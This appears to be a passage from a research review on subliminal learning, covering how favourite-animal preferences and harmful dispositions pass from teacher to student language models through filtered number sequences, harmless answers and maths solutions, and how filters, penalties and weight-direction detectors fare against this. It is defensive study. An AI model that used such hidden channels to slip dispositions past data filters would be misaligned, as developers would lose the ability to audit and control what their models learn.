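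The type of model may also matter. In Pythia, much of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, students of the same model still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier researchers shuffled the numbers of larger chat models, which kept the frequencies but destroyed the order, and little transfer remained. An unrelated model may pick up frequencies more easily than patterns in the order. All the models that Tang and colleagues trained on number sequences were small and had no chat training, so their results may not hold for large chat models.

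Tang and colleagues had more consistent success with another form of distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. A preference for bears passed on in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from different families. But with this method, the teacher's higher probability for "bear" is directly included in what the student learns from. When the researchers used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed animal names from them, almost no preference passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

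### Related traits in the student

A student may acquire a different trait from the one its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals, then measured how training on the teacher's output changed the student's probability for all 30. Teachers and students were copies of the same model. For each possible answer, the gain is

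gain = ln(probability after training / probability before)

averaged over ten questions. Some other answer gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases, or 75%. This sounds like a failure to transmit the trait, but if the gains were random, one of the 29 other answers would come out ahead 97% of the time. The teacher's own trait therefore did much better than chance, and the gains were concentrated among similar traits. When the teacher's favourite colour was vermilion, for instance, the gain was 10.9 for red, 6.2 for scarlet and only 0.2 for vermilion.

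Steering predicted this pattern better than most other measures. Zhao and Zhong added each teacher's direction to the untrained student and recorded which answers became more likely. Across twelve sets of experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, these changes correlated with the changes from training at 0.35 to 0.81. This supports the account by Blank and colleagues. It also means a developer who knows the teacher's trait can roughly forecast the side effects before training.

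When a teacher had two favourite colours, one colour gained and the other lost in 58% of pairs with opposed directions, compared with 22% of pairs with aligned directions. These experiments did not include values. If values behave like colours, a teacher with a preference for security might produce a student with a stronger preference for conformity, which is next to security on Schwartz's circle, and a teacher with two conflicting values might pass on only one of them.

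### From favourite animals to harmful dispositions

A preference for a particular animal, colour, tree or city is not a value in Schwartz's sense, because it is not a goal and does not guide choices across situations. A disposition to give harmful answers is closer to being one, since it conflicts with benevolence in many settings.

A malicious disposition can pass from one model to another through training data. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen teacher instructed to be malicious wrote number sequences, and a Qwen student was trained on them. After training, 29.5% of the student's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with none before. The figure stayed below 1% when both models were Llama, and in all six combinations where the teacher and student were different models.

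Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used more realistic text. They fine-tuned teachers on harmful responses to one kind of request, such as medical advice, which made the teachers harmful more generally. The teachers then answered harmless requests on 29 topics, and another model removed every answer that looked misaligned. The researchers trained students, which began as copies of the teachers' original model, on the remaining answers. They also tried replacing the harmless requests with mathematics problems, and tried two kinds of distillation that use the teacher's probabilities. The table shows how often students based on Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful but coherent answers. The original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

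| What the student learned from | Harmless requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Its own text, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's text and all its probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The results for mathematics are lower but more striking, because the filter may have missed some harmful leaning in the answers to ordinary requests. Students also became more harmful, at 21.8%, when they learned from the teacher's probabilities on correct solutions that the teacher had not written.

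Where the harm appeared depended more on the teacher than on the text. Askin and colleagues used one teacher that was harmful as a medical tutor and another that was harmful when summarising sports news. Students of the medical teacher gave harmful answers about 52% of the time, whichever teacher had written the text, compared with 13% to 16% for students of the sports teacher.

Good behaviour also transferred. Askin and colleagues used a well-behaved teacher and ordinary requests to retrain students that narrow fine-tuning had made harmful. All three methods brought harmful answers close to the original level. These students had learned to behave well before the harmful fine-tuning, so the teacher was restoring a disposition rather than creating one. The experiments also scored only what the models wrote, not whether they would act on it.

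### Filtering, detection and other defences

These experiments show that filtering the text isn't enough to prevent the transfer. Filtering also didn't help when the student wrote the text itself. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, a judge model removed 15% to 20% of the student's text for looking misaligned, and the student still became just as harmful.

A simple precaution is to choose a teacher that doesn't share the student's starting weights. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this prevents most transfer through number sequences, but Tang and colleagues' results show that it doesn't guarantee safety, especially if the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities.

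Developers who know which trait they want to prevent can monitor it during training. Liu and colleagues measured how far a model leans toward the trait from the probabilities it gives to a fixed set of answers, and added a penalty to the training whenever this measure left a narrow band around its starting value. In Qwen, the penalty reduced misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4%, the choice of owls from 30.7% to 1.7% and the choice of whales from 48.1% to 0.3%. Accuracy on the number task fell by at most 0.14 points in Qwen, but by about 4 points in the animal experiments with Llama. Keeping all of the student's outputs close to the original model's requires no knowledge of the trait, but it lowered accuracy by about 12 points for a similar reduction in misaligned answers.

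Weaker restraints may only delay the transfer. *Liminal training* holds the student close to the original model at first, then gradually loosens the restraint. It had worked in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment it reduced the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%, and the student learned the skill faster as the restraint weakened.

The harder problem is a trait that nobody has thought to look for. Egan and colleagues find such traits by comparing what a model learns from several datasets by the same teacher. They fine-tune the original model on each dataset separately and record the changes in its weights. The trait should change the weights by a similar amount every time, while the skills differ from task to task. The method divides the average change by its variance, much as the linear discriminant does for activations:

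u = S⁻¹m

Here m is the average change in the weights and S is the covariance matrix of the changes across datasets. For example, the trait might contribute 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9 to the changes from four datasets, and a skill might contribute 9, 1, 9 and 1. The averages are 1 and 5, so the average change mostly reflects the skill. But the variances are 0.01 and 16, and dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.3 for the skill.

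Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with animal preferences and ten kinds of text. They computed the direction from nine datasets and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. In every case they report, some strength of removal eliminated the preference without harming performance on the task. To find out what an unknown direction represents, they subtracted it several times. The model then named the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. Subtracting a direction more than once reverses it, so one might have expected the model to avoid the animal instead. The method needs several varied datasets from one teacher, and the researchers have not tried it on harmful dispositions or on traits that appear only under certain conditions.

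Other researchers look for traces in the finished model or in the data. Madl's *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a detector for traits stored in the vectors a model uses to turn activations into words. In the setting tested, the detector ranked an affected case above a clean one with a probability of over 0.99, and adjusting those vectors repaired the model. Madl sees the main remaining risk as behaviour that appears only under certain conditions and is stored in the model's other layers. For this, Madl suggests relying on records of where training data came from and rules for its use. Hadley and Gultepe's *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that the training steps a dataset would produce are a promising sign of a hidden trait, but that the average activations on the data were not informative.
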